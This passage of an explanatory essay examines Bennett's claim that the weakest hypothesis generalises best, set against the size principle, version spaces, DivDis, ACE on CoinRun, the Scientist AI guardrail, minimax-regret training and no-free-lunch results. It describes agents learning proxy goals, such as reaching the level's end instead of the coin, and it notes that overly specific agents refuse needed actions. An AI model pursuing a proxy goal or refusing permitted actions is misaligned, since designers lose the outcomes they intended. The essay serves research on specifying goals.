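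In each trial, the program drew between 4 and 14 of the 16 strings as examples. It then computed the weakest and the shortest models that fitted them, both expressed in propositional logic, which joins simple facts with "and", "or" and "not". Bennett ran 75 to 256 trials for each number of examples, with fewer for the larger numbers because those trials took longer. A model generalised if it produced exactly the 16 correct strings. He also recorded the average share of the correct strings that a model recovered. The table shows the settings he reports, with 95% confidence intervals for the generalisation rates.

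| Operation | Examples | Exact success, weakest | Exact success, shortest | Share recovered, weakest | Share recovered, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | .11 ± .039 | .10 ± .037 | .75 | .48 |
| Addition | 10 | .27 ± .064 | .13 ± .048 | .91 | .69 |
| Addition | 14 | .68 ± .106 | .24 ± .097 | .98 | .91 |
| Multiplication | 6 | .05 ± .026 | .01 ± .011 | .74 | .58 |
| Multiplication | 10 | .16 ± .045 | .08 ± .034 | .86 | .78 |
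| Multiplication | 14 | .46 ± .061 | .21 ± .050 | .96 | .93 |

With 14 examples of addition, when only two strings were missing, the weakest model was exactly right in 68% of trials and the shortest in 24%. With six examples, the rates were 11% and 10% and their intervals overlap almost completely, so the experiment shows no difference in exact success. The weakest model still recovered more of the correct strings, 75% against 48%, but this measure favours weak hypotheses because it does not penalise them for also permitting wrong strings. The rate of exact success is the fairer comparison, and with 10 or 14 examples it was higher for the weakest model in both operations.

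Bennett (2023) reports that the weakest model's rate was 1.1 to 5 times that of the shortest. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, describes this as an improvement of 110–500%, which overstates it, since 1.1 times is an improvement of 10%. The factor of five comes from multiplication with six examples, where the rates were 5% and 1%. Even with 256 trials, those rates would mean about 13 successes against 3.

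Bennett's doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), adds that weakness helps most when examples are few. This is true of the share of strings recovered, but the weakest model's advantage in exact success at addition grew with more examples, from almost nothing with six to 44 percentage points with 14.

The proof assumes that all tasks are equally probable, but the trials used two familiar operations, so these results do not follow from it. They are separate evidence that weakness can help on structured problems, although the problems were tiny, with only sixteen correct strings for each operation.

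Bennett also uses weakness to explain the success of DeepMind's Apperception Engine, which infers rules from sequences of observations. The engine considers only universal rules, ones that apply to every object of a kind, and its developers chose a language in which such rules are easy to state. They motivated this design with Kant's philosophy. Bennett's simpler explanation is that universal rules are weak. He notes that the design works only for problems that the chosen language can describe with universal rules, and he does not measure the weakness of any rule the engine produced.

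### The same idea under later names

In his 2025 survey, Bennett calls the preference for weak hypotheses "w-maxing". He contrasts it with "simp-maxing", the preference for simple ones, and "scale-maxing", the use of more data and computing power. He describes simplicity as a property of a hypothesis's form and weakness as a property of its function, and he sees no conflict in pursuing both. In the thesis he compares a weaker hypothesis to a tool that can do more jobs, as a hammer can also serve as a weapon or a paperweight. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) replaces the 2023 paper's terms for the parts of a task, "situations", "decisions" and "models", with "inputs", "outputs" and "policies".

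Bennett (2026), in *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom*, renames weakness "freedom" because "people hated the name weakness". He also proves a new theorem about learners in new contexts. Each context requires a non-empty set of outputs, chosen at random with every such set equally likely. If there are *k* possible outputs and the learner permits *a* of them, it permits all the required ones with probability (2^a − 1)/(2^k − 1). For several independent contexts, these probabilities multiply.

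On a single CoinRun level where no route leads to both the coin and the end, the possible successes are "coin only" and "end only". The hypothesis "coin or end" permits every required output with probability 3/3, while "coin" does so with probability 1/3. Bennett states that this theorem concerns compatibility and does not penalise permitting extra outputs. He writes that exact correctness would require a rule about which outputs are forbidden.

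The assumption about tasks has also become more general. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) presents the weakest correct hypothesis as the best choice on average whenever the unseen requirements are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two leaves the probabilities unchanged. The learner then has no reason to expect one unseen requirement more than another.

### Working out what someone intends

Bennett was interested in intent before he formally defined weakness. In *Symbol Emergence and The Solutions to Any Task*, Bennett (2021) defines intent along with tasks and their solutions, and argues that an agent that always finds the right kind of solution could also learn language and model what others intend. Someone's past behaviour serves as the child task, and the observer has to infer the goal behind it.

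Bennett and Maruyama (2021), in *Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, apply the idea to ethics. They consider pairs of a situation and a response, and ask which pairs most people in some population would accept. A machine that memorised a list of acceptable pairs would have no answer for a situation outside the list. They want the machine to find a sentence that is true of exactly the acceptable pairs, and to treat that sentence as part of every goal it pursues. Because the sentence is explicit, the machine could also use it to explain its choices.

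Many sentences will fit any set of examples. Bennett and Maruyama choose the weakest, or least constraining, sentence that is both necessary and sufficient to reproduce the examples in the situations they cover. A sentence does not qualify, however weak it is, if it accepts a response that the examples rule out, so the preference for weakness cannot override an exception the machine has observed. The method still depends on representative examples and on who supplies them. Bennett and Maruyama warn that a machine brought up by criminals would learn the criminals' norms.

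They also expect the weakest sentence to ignore accidental correlations, as long as the real causes are observable. CoinRun's training levels don't meet that condition. The weakest goal that fits them is "coin or end", which an agent can satisfy through the accidental feature alone, by reaching the end of the level without getting the coin.

*On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors* (Bennett, 2023) gives a formal procedure for inferring intent. Bennett begins with the philosopher Paul Grice's view that a speaker means what they intend to convey, and he treats an intention as a goal, written as a statement in the formal language. When another individual's action causes an observer to decide differently than it otherwise would have, the observer treats that experience as a child task and looks for the parent task.

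1. It collects the goals that would explain the behaviour, which are the tasks that share at least one model with the experience.
2. It keeps those that it would itself most prefer to pursue.
3. From these, it picks the one with the largest extension.

If the observer knew nothing about the other individual, it would skip the middle step and choose the weakest explanation overall. Bennett includes that step because members of a species tend to have similar feelings and preferences, so an observer's own preferences are a reasonable guide to someone else's. He and Maruyama had suggested a mechanism for this, the mirror symbol hypothesis. Mirror neurons are brain cells that fire both when someone performs an action and when they watch another person perform it. Similarly, the machine would use one symbol for both its own actions and those it observes, so it would interpret other people's behaviour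 through its own experience.

In the coin game, the goal an observer infers depends on the observer's own preferences. The observer watches a friend play the training levels, where the friend always gets the coin and reaches the end. An observer who likes coins best will conclude that the friend wants the coin, while one who cares most about finishing levels will conclude that the friend wants to reach the end. Only an observer who likes all four goals equally will choose by weakness, and so choose "coin or end". Weakness acts as a tie-breaker in this procedure, and whether the procedure gets the right answer depends on the observer's resemblance to the friend.

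A machine would therefore need something like human preferences to use the procedure on people. Bennett proposes simulating human feelings and training models to form weak representations. Bennett and Maruyama concede that building suitable substitutes for pleasure, pain and hunger "seems a very difficult proposition". Neither paper reports an experiment in which a machine infers anyone's intent.

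In the 2023 paper, Bennett also argues that the language models of the time neither meant what they wrote nor understood what people meant. He suggests that they may need so much data because they are trained to find any function that fits the data, not specifically a weak one. As an illustration, he describes asking Bing Chat in February 2023 about a little-known person whose jobs and hobbies appeared on different websites. The chatbot concluded that several people shared the name. It had formed several narrow explanations where one broader one would have covered everything. This is a single anecdote about an early product, and Bennett did not measure the weakness of anything inside the model.

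The procedure also requires the observer's vocabulary to be able to express the other individual's goal. An observer that can describe positions but not coins will never have "coin" among its candidate goals, however many levels it watches.

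## Two other answers: the most specific hypothesis, or several at once

Someone wants certain numbers between 1 and 100, and the learner knows only that 6 and 12 are among them. Bennett's count favours "even numbers" over "multiples of 3" by 2^17 to 1. Suppose the person then gives eight more examples, all multiples of 6. "Even numbers" still fits, but few people would believe it, because someone who wanted even numbers would probably have mentioned 4, 8 or 10 by now.

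In 2001 the psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths used what they call the size principle to explain judgements of this kind. The principle assumes strong sampling, which means each example is a random draw from the set of things the person wants. If that set has s members, the chance of drawing any particular one is 1/s, and the chance of drawing a particular series of n examples is (1/s)^n.

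If two sets contain the same three examples, and one set has 10 members and the other has 100, the examples have a probability of one in a thousand under the first set and one in a million under the second. They therefore favour the smaller set by 1,000 to 1, and a fourth example would make it 10,000 to 1. The learner multiplies this ratio by the odds it started with, so a learner that initially thought the larger set 1,000 times as likely would be undecided after three examples. In the opening example, there are 50 even numbers and 16 multiples of 6, so ten examples favour "multiples of 6" by (50/16)^10, or about 89,000 to 1.

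With enough examples, the size principle overcomes even a strong preference for weakness. If each set starts with a weight of 2 to the power of its size, the set of 100 begins with an advantage of 2^90, or about 10^27, over the set of 10. Each example divides this advantage by ten, so the smaller set becomes more probable at the 28th.

Used alone, though, the size principle would lead a learner to memorise its examples. The smallest set containing 6 and 12 is the list "6 and 12", and two examples favour that list over "multiples of 6" by 64 to 1. Psychologists' models avoid this by starting from a limited range of natural hypotheses, such as primes or multiples of 7, that excludes arbitrary lists. The size principle is a rule for weighing evidence, so a learner that uses it still needs a prior.

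The effect disappears under weak sampling, in which cases are chosen independently of what the person wants and the person only says whether each one qualifies. The number 6 is then equally likely to come up whatever set the person has in mind, so every set that fits the examples gives them the same probability. The ratio of 1,000 to 1 becomes 1 to 1, and the choice between sets depends only on the prior. Mixed sampling gives a ratio in between. If each example is equally likely to be drawn from the wanted set or from all 100 numbers, three examples favour the set of 10 over the full set by about 166 to 1.

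People seem to be partly sensitive to this difference. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when strong sampling was explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified, but they did not follow it consistently.

In the coin game, a learner that assumes strong sampling treats every success as a random draw from the outcomes the designer wants. "Coin and end" permits one outcome and "coin" permits two, so ten successes favour "coin and end" by 1,024 to 1. That inference would be a mistake, because the level generator puts the coin at the end whatever the designer wants. Weak sampling describes CoinRun better, and under it even 100,000 training levels provide no evidence about which of the four goals is right. Strong sampling is more plausible when a person picks demonstrations to show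 what they want.

### Guesses that the next example can correct

Linguists have a separate argument for specific hypotheses. Children hear many grammatical sentences, but adults seldom tell them which sentences are ungrammatical. If a child's guess at a rule is too narrow, someone will eventually say a sentence that falls outside it, and the child can widen the rule. But if the guess is too broad, every grammatical sentence will fit it, so hearing more of them won't expose the mistake. Under the subset principle, which the computational linguist Robert Berwick formulated in the 1980s, a learner should therefore never guess a language if a smaller language within it also fits the sentences heard so far.

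Children do not always obey it. Many English-speaking children say "goed" for a while and then stop, mostly without correction. The size principle is one possible explanation. A rule that permits both "went" and "goed" spreads its probability over more sentences than a rule that permits only "went". Under strong sampling, the broader rule therefore becomes steadily less probable as the child hears "went" hundreds of times without hearing "goed", even though none of these examples contradicts it.

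The philosopher Karl Popper also preferred hypotheses that forbid more, because critics have more chances to refute them and so find their errors quickly. He accepted the law behind Bennett's rule, that a statement is at least as probable as any statement that implies it. But he drew the opposite conclusion from it, arguing that scientists who wanted only high probability would do best to assert almost nothing. His advice is good when tests are frequent and failing one does little harm.

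When an agent learns a goal, it matters a lot how the designer discovers an error. Suppose the designer wants the coin. An agent with the goal "coin and end" will leave the coin alone on a level where it cannot reach both. The designer can widen the goal by adding that level as a new positive example. An agent with the goal "coin or end" may run past the coin, and only a negative example will correct it. Either mistake loses one coin in this game. If the mistake were deleting someone's backups, the over-general goal would be far worse, because the designer would get the negative example only after the damage.

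An agent that follows a very specific hypothesis may refuse to act in most of the situations where it should act. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no features describe each situation, which allows about a million combinations, and that the person would approve of acting in all of them. An agent that acts only in combinations it has seen approved would, after 1,000 different examples, still refuse to act in 99.9% of them. Refusing can also be dangerous, as with a medical alarm that stays silent about any unfamiliar set of symptoms.

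### Keeping every goal that fits

A learner can also keep every hypothesis that fits the examples so far instead of choosing one. Tom Mitchell introduced this set in the late 1970s as the version space. A computer can store a large version space compactly by recording only its two boundaries, the most general hypotheses that fit and the most specific ones. A positive example may make the specific boundary more general, and a negative example may make the general boundary more specific. One hypothesis remains when the two boundaries meet.

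In the coin game, the general boundary is "coin or end", which is Bennett's choice, and the specific boundary is "coin and end". "Coin" and "end" lie between them. All four goals permit "both" and forbid "neither", so the learner can be sure about those outcomes. They differ on "coin only" and "end only", so the learner should ask the designer about those. If the designer says that "coin only" is a success, "coin" and "coin or end" remain. If the designer then says that "end only" is a failure, only "coin" is left.

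Two questions are few, but the number grows quickly if the learner considers every possible goal. For any new outcome, exactly half of the goals that fit what the learner has seen permit it, because each goal that permits the outcome can be paired with one that differs only in forbidding it. The learner therefore has to ask about every new outcome and never generalises. Mitchell used this argument to show that learning requires a bias.

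Restricting the list of possible goals makes each question far more useful. With 1,000 candidates, ten yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the goal if each one splits the remaining candidates about evenly. If the intended goal isn't on the list, the learner may eliminate every candidate, which reveals the problem, or it may become confident in a wrong one. A single mistaken answer can also permanently eliminate the right goal, so methods for noisy examples, such as maximum-entropy inference of rewards, use probabilities instead of ruling goals out.

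### Networks that disagree on purpose

Nobody can list all the functions that a large neural network might learn, so Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train a few that differ in useful ways. In their example, a classifier trained to tell cows from camels, using only pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, may learn to recognise either the animal or the background. If the system has learned both functions, one labelled picture of a cow in the desert would show which one is intended.

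Their method, DivDis, gives one network several output layers, called heads, that each act as a separate classifier. Training rewards every head for labelling the training examples correctly. On unlabelled examples from the new situation, it also pushes the heads' answers towards statistical independence, so that one head's answer is little help in predicting another's. Lee and colleagues chose independence over opposition because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would be relying on the same feature. A person then labels the few cases on which the heads differ most, and the system keeps the head that gets the most of these right.

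Suppose that the four outcomes in the coin game are equally common among the unlabelled levels. "Coin" and "end" are then independent, since half the levels with the coin also have the end, and so do half the levels without it. No other pair of the four goals is independent. For instance, "coin and end" can be true only when "coin or end" is. Two heads trained with this criterion should therefore learn "coin" and "end", the pair that matters most in CoinRun.

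The method worked well on several image tasks with this kind of ambiguity. In one, the training pictures showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. Lee and colleagues measured each system's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis with two heads reached 82.4%, while an ordinary pair of separately trained networks reached 34.8%. Using the same kind of questions to choose the better network from the ordinary pair raised accuracy only to 36.0%, so the questions helped very little unless the candidates differed. DivDis also did better with 4 labelled pictures from the new situation than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

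Results on a dataset of celebrity faces were weaker. With each method's settings tuned for accuracy on its worst group, DivDis reached 55.0% and the best rival 81.1%. With settings tuned for average accuracy instead, DivDis stayed at 55.0% and that rival fell to 40.6%. DivDis also needs unlabelled cases in which the competing features predict different labels, so the designer must already have some access to the new situation.

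Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar idea to CoinRun itself, using a proprietary algorithm called ACE. After the usual training, their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, going mainly to the right and receiving no reward information. ACE then produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for going to the right. A person looked at one picture typical of high scores for each function and picked the correct function, which supplied a single bit of information. The researchers then trained the agent for another 100,000 time steps, using the rewards that function estimated.

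The resulting agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. A "prudent" version, which received no human answer and pursued the average of the two candidate rewards, got it in 65.42%, which is half the improvement. Keeping both candidate rewards therefore helped even when nobody said which was right, and the human answer added an equal gain.

One question was enough because the learner had kept only two candidates, "coin" and "end". Keeping fewer candidates reduces the number of questions but can exclude the true goal. If the designer had been happy with either the coin or the end, the true goal would have been "coin or end". The designer would then have said that "coin only" was a success, and the learner would have wrongly concluded that "end only" was a failure.

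### Uncertainty as a brake

Some questions cannot wait for a human answer, and some goals may stay ambiguous indefinitely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would consider many explanations at once and use its uncertainty to limit what other systems do. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would answer questions with probabilities based on those theories. The system would have no goals of its own. Used as a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an AI agent's proposed action would cause various kinds of harm, and block the action if the risk exceeded a limit set by people.

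Bengio and colleagues expect such a system to become safer with more computing power, because more computation should bring it closer to the correct probabilities, which are the single best solution to its training objective. Their proposal is a research plan, and its safety depends on how well a real system can approximate those probabilities.

Suppose an agent in the coin game proposes to finish a level without the coin. The chance that the designer does not want this is 1/2 if the four goals are equally probable, and 1/3 if they are weighted by weakness. A guardrail with a 5% limit would block the plan under either prior, so the choice between them makes no practical difference. The agent could still go for both the coin and the end of the level.

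However, the guardrail fails if the prior is bad enough. In the vocabulary with no word for coins, "end" takes 3 bits and "coin" takes 15. Weighting by length makes the chance that "end only" is unwanted about 0.02%, so the guardrail allows the plan. A Bayesian learner's caution works only if its prior gives the intended goal a reasonable probability. A learner that uses a version space ignores weights, so it would still ask about "end only", but it would also ask about many far-fetched possibilities.

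### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Another approach changes the training so that fewer goals fit. To make more of the rare levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing levels by regret, the difference between the best score that any agent could expect on a level and the score that this agent can expect. If V(π; θ) is the expected score of a policy π on a level θ, then the regret is

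G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where the maximum is over all policies π′. Scores always count the true goal.

The formal setting divides levels into two kinds. On a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. On a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is best for the proxy loses more than some amount C under the true goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. The dangerous case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

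Ordinary training stops within some tolerance ε of the best average score, so it may return a proxy-seeking policy if α is no larger than ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy can be perfect for the proxy in deployment while losing more than β × C under the true goal. For example, suppose the coin is worth 1 point, 1% of training levels separate the coin from the end, and the tolerance is 2%. An agent that always ignores the coin on those levels loses only 0.01 points on average, so training may stop with this policy. If 90% of deployment levels separate the two, the agent will lose 0.9 points on average in deployment.

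The goal under minimax expected regret is instead to find the policy with the smallest regret on its own worst mix of levels. For the agent that ignores the coin, that mix contains only levels with moved coins. The agent's regret is then 1, far above the tolerance of 0.02.

1. The policy can see which level it is on, so a single policy could play every level perfectly. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0.
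2. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the worst.
3. The deployment levels are one such mix, so the policy loses at most ε there.

The guarantee covers every proxy at once, so nobody has to identify the proxy beforehand. Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best possible score on every mix of levels must be an approximate solution to the minimax-regret problem. The guarantee weakens by the amount of regret the adversary fails to find. It can also weaken when the agent cannot see the whole level, because some regret is then unavoidable and the adversary may concentrate on that.

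The proof makes two large assumptions. The designer must be able to train the agent on distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them, and the reward must be correct on those levels. In the coin game, the training program must already score "coin only" as a success and "end only" as a failure. CoinRun meets this condition because its reward depends only on the coin. Many human instructions don't meet it because the person has never considered the unusual case. Minimax regret can give more weight to rare evidence about a goal only if someone supplies that evidence.

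### The grid-world results

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small mazes with a simulated mouse as the agent. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The last column of the table gives the approximate share at which ordinary training on random levels stopped producing the proxy goal.

| Maze | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
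|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | cheese is elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese and dish are apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys as well | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 and 10 | 10% |

Below those shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and reached the corner or the dish, so they had kept their skills but were following the wrong goal.

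The researchers compared ordinary training with two methods that approximate the adversary. Prioritized level replay stores 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the stored levels, such as moving a wall, and keeps the new versions if their regret is high. When 1% of the levels in Cheese in the Corner were distinguishing levels, ordinary training produced the proxy goal, while every regret-based method produced the true goal. In Cheese on a Dish, with very few distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training protected against the proxy goal less well than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

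The results depended heavily on the estimate of regret, which requires the best possible score on a level. A program can calculate that score exactly in these simple mazes, and ACCEL with exact scores remained robust in all three at every share above zero. No such program exists for realistic tasks, so the researchers also tried an estimate based on the agent's best score so far on each level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. Chests are scarce on the distinguishing levels there, so the agent rarely gets a high score by chance. Because its best score stays low, its regret looks small, and ACCEL neglects the levels that would have corrected the agent.

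All the methods also failed when distinguishing levels were too rare to find. In the main experiments, ACCEL could move walls but not the cheese, so it could copy distinguishing levels but not create them. A variant that could move the cheese prevented the failure even when the original training levels contained no distinguishing ones. Someone had to decide to let the cheese move, much as someone has to include the intended goal among a learner's candidates. The regret-based methods also took about twice as long to run as ordinary training, and maps of the agents' scores still showed positions where an agent failed to get the cheese.

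A simpler adversary that looked for low scores instead of high regret filled about 80% of its store with mazes in which the mouse could not reach the cheese, and its agents did poorly even on ordinary levels. Impossible levels have no regret because no policy could do better on them, so an adversary that estimates regret accurately ignores them.

A further experiment showed the effect of inductive bias. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input had represented the dish in six layers and the cheese in one, which made the dish easier to learn about. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues cut the dish to one layer, even ordinary training became fairly resistant to the proxy goal, including when distinguishing levels were rare. With the same rewards and mazes, the extra layers made ordinary training much more likely to produce the proxy goal, but they made little difference to the regret-based methods.

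## Is the weakest hypothesis really the likeliest to generalise?

Bennett's proof ranks "coin or end" above "coin", and "coin" above "coin and end", but the ranking is different under the definition of generalising in Bennett's 2023 paper. By that definition, a hypothesis generalises to a parent task only if it is a model of that task, which requires exact correctness. Step 4 of the proof requires only compatibility, which is easier to achieve.

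### Two counts of the same parents

Suppose the parent task adds levels with moved coins, so that "coin only" and "end only" both become possible. The designer may want neither outcome, either one, or both, so there are four possible parents. In the table, a goal is "loose" if it permits everything the designer wants and something else, and "wrong" if it excludes something the designer wants.

| Goal | Designer wants neither | Wants "coin only" | Wants "end only" | Wants both | Compatible | Exactly correct |
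|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coin or end | loose | loose | loose | exact | 4/4 | 1/4 |
| coin | loose | exact | wrong | wrong | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| end | loose | wrong | exact | wrong | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| coin and end | exact | wrong | wrong | wrong | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Bennett's figures are in the "compatible" column, but under his own definition of generalising, the correct column is the last one, where all four goals tie. The second column of parents covers the case of a designer who wants the coin. In that column, "coin or end" is loose because it also permits running to the end without the coin.

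The tie also holds in larger examples. Let h be any hypothesis that fits the child, and let S be any larger set of situations that a parent might have.

1. Within those situations, h permits a definite set of decisions, Z_S ∩ Z_h.
2. By definition, h is a model of the parent only if the parent's correct decisions are exactly that set.
3. For each S, therefore, exactly one parent has h as a model. (It is a genuine parent, because its correct decisions include all of the child's.)
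4. The number of parents to which h generalises is then the number of larger sets of situations, and that number is the same for every h that fits the child.

If all tasks are equally probable, as Bennett assumes, every hypothesis that fits the child task is equally likely to generalise, regardless of its weakness or length.

Proposition 2, the claim that weakness is necessary, has the same gap. It relies on the requirement that a model permit at least as many decisions as there are correct decisions in the parent, but the definition also sets an upper limit. If the parent covers all four outcomes of the coin game and two of them are correct, a goal that permits three cannot be a model. Weakening a hypothesis helps it meet the lower limit but also makes it more likely to exceed the upper one.

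One of Bennett's conclusions is that no other proxy can match weakness everywhere and beat it somewhere. This is true because all the averages are equal, so any rule that beats weakness somewhere must lose to it somewhere else. But it does not help his case, because the same is true of a rule that picks the shortest hypothesis, or the most specific one.

### No free lunch

This tie is a case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in several versions in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain it with eight kinds of bowls of oatmeal, which differ in temperature, colour and smell. A learner has tasted six kinds and must predict whether each of the other two will be tasty. Whatever it predicts, it gets both right under one of the four possible answers, one right under two of them, and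 neither right under the last. The same pattern holds for each goal in the coin game, so the tie covers the average number of mistakes as well as the chance of a perfect score. *Limitations*, a section of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, points out that the tie extends even to a predictor that does worst on the training examples.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald call the uniform assumption unmotivated and argue that it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, so they do not conclude that all learning methods are equally good. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, illustrate the point with the colour of the sky. If every possible history of sky colours is equally probable, the observed colours carry no information about the unobserved ones, and after a thousand years of blue skies, tomorrow's is as likely to be green as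 blue.

In his thesis, Bennett defends the assumption that all tasks are equally probable as "eminently reasonable" and regards any alternative as an unnecessary extra assumption. But uniformity is itself a strong claim about the world. It means that nothing the designer has approved so far bears on what the designer will approve next, which makes it an odd basis for a theory of how to learn from examples.

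The theorem is an equally strong objection to simplicity, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) acknowledges. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives the general relationship, in which a learner's performance is the inner product (the sum of the products of corresponding entries) of two lists of numbers, one describing the learner and the other describing how probable each target is. A bias therefore helps to the extent that the two lists match.

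Lattimore and Hutter defend simplicity by replacing the uniform distribution with Solomonoff's prior and proving that some learner then does better than guessing. Suppose a learner has seen all but a fixed number of cases, every label was 1, and it predicts 1 for the rest. As the problem grows, the prior probability of the rule "always 1" stays above a fixed positive level because a short program can compute it. Each rule that switches to 0 on one of the few unseen cases becomes steadily less probable. The learner therefore does better than guessing here, and it can do at least as well as guessing in other situations.

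Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak" because it guarantees an advantage but not a large one. They also warn that a non-uniform distribution does not by itself guarantee an advantage, because all learners perform equally well under some non-uniform distributions with the right symmetries.

They add an example that resembles CoinRun. There are sixteen strings of four binary digits, and the correct label for each is its first digit. If the learner sees only the eight strings that begin with 0, every label is 0, and the simplest rule that fits is probably "always 0". That rule is wrong about all eight remaining strings. If the strings it saw had been chosen at random, the learner would very probably have found the right rule. CoinRun's training levels were similarly one-sided, because the coin was always at the end. A simple target rule doesn't help much when the training examples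 leave out the cases that distinguish it from other rules.

### What if the designer wants most outcomes, or few?

Much of the dispute turns on a single number. Suppose there are m unseen outcomes and the designer wants each of them with probability p, independently of the others. A hypothesis that permits a of them is exactly right if two things happen:

- The designer wants all a of the outcomes it permits, which has probability p^a.
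- The designer wants none of the m − a outcomes it excludes, which has probability (1 − p)^(m − a).

The chance that a hypothesis is exactly correct is therefore p^a × (1 − p)^(m − a). Each additional outcome it permits multiplies this chance by p/(1 − p). If p is above one half, this factor is greater than 1, so the weakest hypothesis is the most likely to be exactly right. If p is below one half, the most specific hypothesis is the most likely. If p is exactly one half, the factor is 1 and all the hypotheses are equally likely, as in the no-free-lunch case.

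| Goal | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| coin or end | 4% | 25% | 64% |
| coin | 16% | 25% | 16% |
| end | 16% | 25% | 16% |
| coin and end | 64% | 25% | 4% |

Compatibility requires only the second of the two conditions. Its probability rises with every extra outcome that a hypothesis permits, whatever p is. Even if there is only a 1% chance that the designer wants each unseen outcome, "coin or end" is the hypothesis most likely to be compatible, though it is almost certainly too loose. Bennett draws the same distinction in the 2026 paper on freedom, where he calls a generator "sound" if everything it can produce is valid and "complete" if it can produce everything valid. He requires both for correctness, whereas the 2023 count measures only completeness.

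Bennett counted "even numbers" as 2^17 times as likely to generalise as "multiples of 3", because it permits 17 more of the undecided numbers. Under the formula, that ratio holds for exact correctness only if the person wants each number with probability 2/3, since p/(1 − p) is then 2. If the probability is 1/3, "multiples of 3" is 2^17 times as likely to be exactly correct. Weighting each goal by 2 to the power of its weakness, as in the earlier version of the Occam bound, also assumes that the designer wants each outcome with probability 2/3.

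In Bennett's trials with binary addition, p was one half, because each situation was a correct string with one bit missing and only one of the two ways to complete it was right. With 14 examples, the weakest model was exactly right far more often than the shortest, even though by the formula weakness should have no advantage when p is one half. This is probably because one rule generates all the correct answers to addition problems, so they are not independent, and weak hypotheses in that language happened to follow the rule better than short ones did.

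In other tasks p is probably well below one half. Bennett's example of a task is chess, where a correct decision is a sequence of moves that ends in victory for one particular player. The other player may win instead, and many games are drawn, so most complete games do not end that way.

"Coin" does not rank first in the table at any value of p. Because the same p applies to "coin only" and "end only", the best choice is to permit both or neither. To settle on "coin", a learner needs a reason to think the designer is more likely to want "coin only" than "end only". Counting permitted outcomes can't provide that reason, because "coin" and "end" permit equally many.

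### When the two mistakes cost different amounts

Exact correctness and the usual form of the no-free-lunch theorem both treat every error as equally bad. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the theorem need not hold if mistakes are scored differently. Lattimore and Hutter mention a 2007 paper by Carroll and Seppi which objects that a mistake in one direction may be worse than a mistake in the other, an objection that matters a great deal for goals.

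Consider one unseen outcome, which the designer wants with probability p. If the learner excludes it, the expected cost is p times the cost of wrongly excluding it. If the learner permits it, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of wrongly permitting it. The learner should therefore permit the outcome when

p × (cost of wrongly excluding) > (1 − p) × (cost of wrongly permitting).

If the costs of mistakes add, a learner can apply this rule to each outcome separately, with a different p for each. The outcomes don't need to be independent, because expected costs add either way. Suppose the designer wants "coin only" with probability 0.9 and "end only" with probability 0.2, and both kinds of mistake cost the same. The learner then permits the first and excludes the second, which gives "coin", a hypothesis that neither weakness nor specificity could pick out.

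The threshold for p is one half when the two possible errors are equally bad, but otherwise it can be almost anywhere between zero and one. If wrongly deleting someone's backups is a thousand times as bad as wrongly refusing to delete them, the learner should permit deletion only when it is more than 99.9% sure that the person wants it. With a medical alarm, missing an emergency may be a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, in which case the device should sound whenever the chance of an emergency exceeds about 0.1%. One household robot might therefore need a very specific hypothesis about when to delete files and a very weak one about when to raise alarms.

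Preferring the weakest hypothesis and preferring the most specific one are both special cases. The weakest hypothesis is best if wrongly permitting an outcome carries no penalty, because the learner should then permit anything that has some chance of being right. The most specific hypothesis is best if wrongly excluding an outcome carries no penalty.

The expected harm from permitting a bad outcome also depends on how often the agent chooses it. An agent with the goal "coin or end" does no harm as long as its second rule, the one that chooses among permitted outcomes, always takes it to the coin. If the agent chooses a bad permitted outcome only one time in a hundred, the expected harm is a hundredth of what it would be if the agent always chose that outcome. But a designer who counts on this is relying on the second rule, which the proof for weakness does not cover.

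### The repaired proof

Bennett revised the proof in his 2025 thesis after Nora Belrose pointed out that he had miscounted the tasks. He credits her in a side note, calls the mistake "a significant error", and says he has corrected it. He kept the final formula but changed what it counts.

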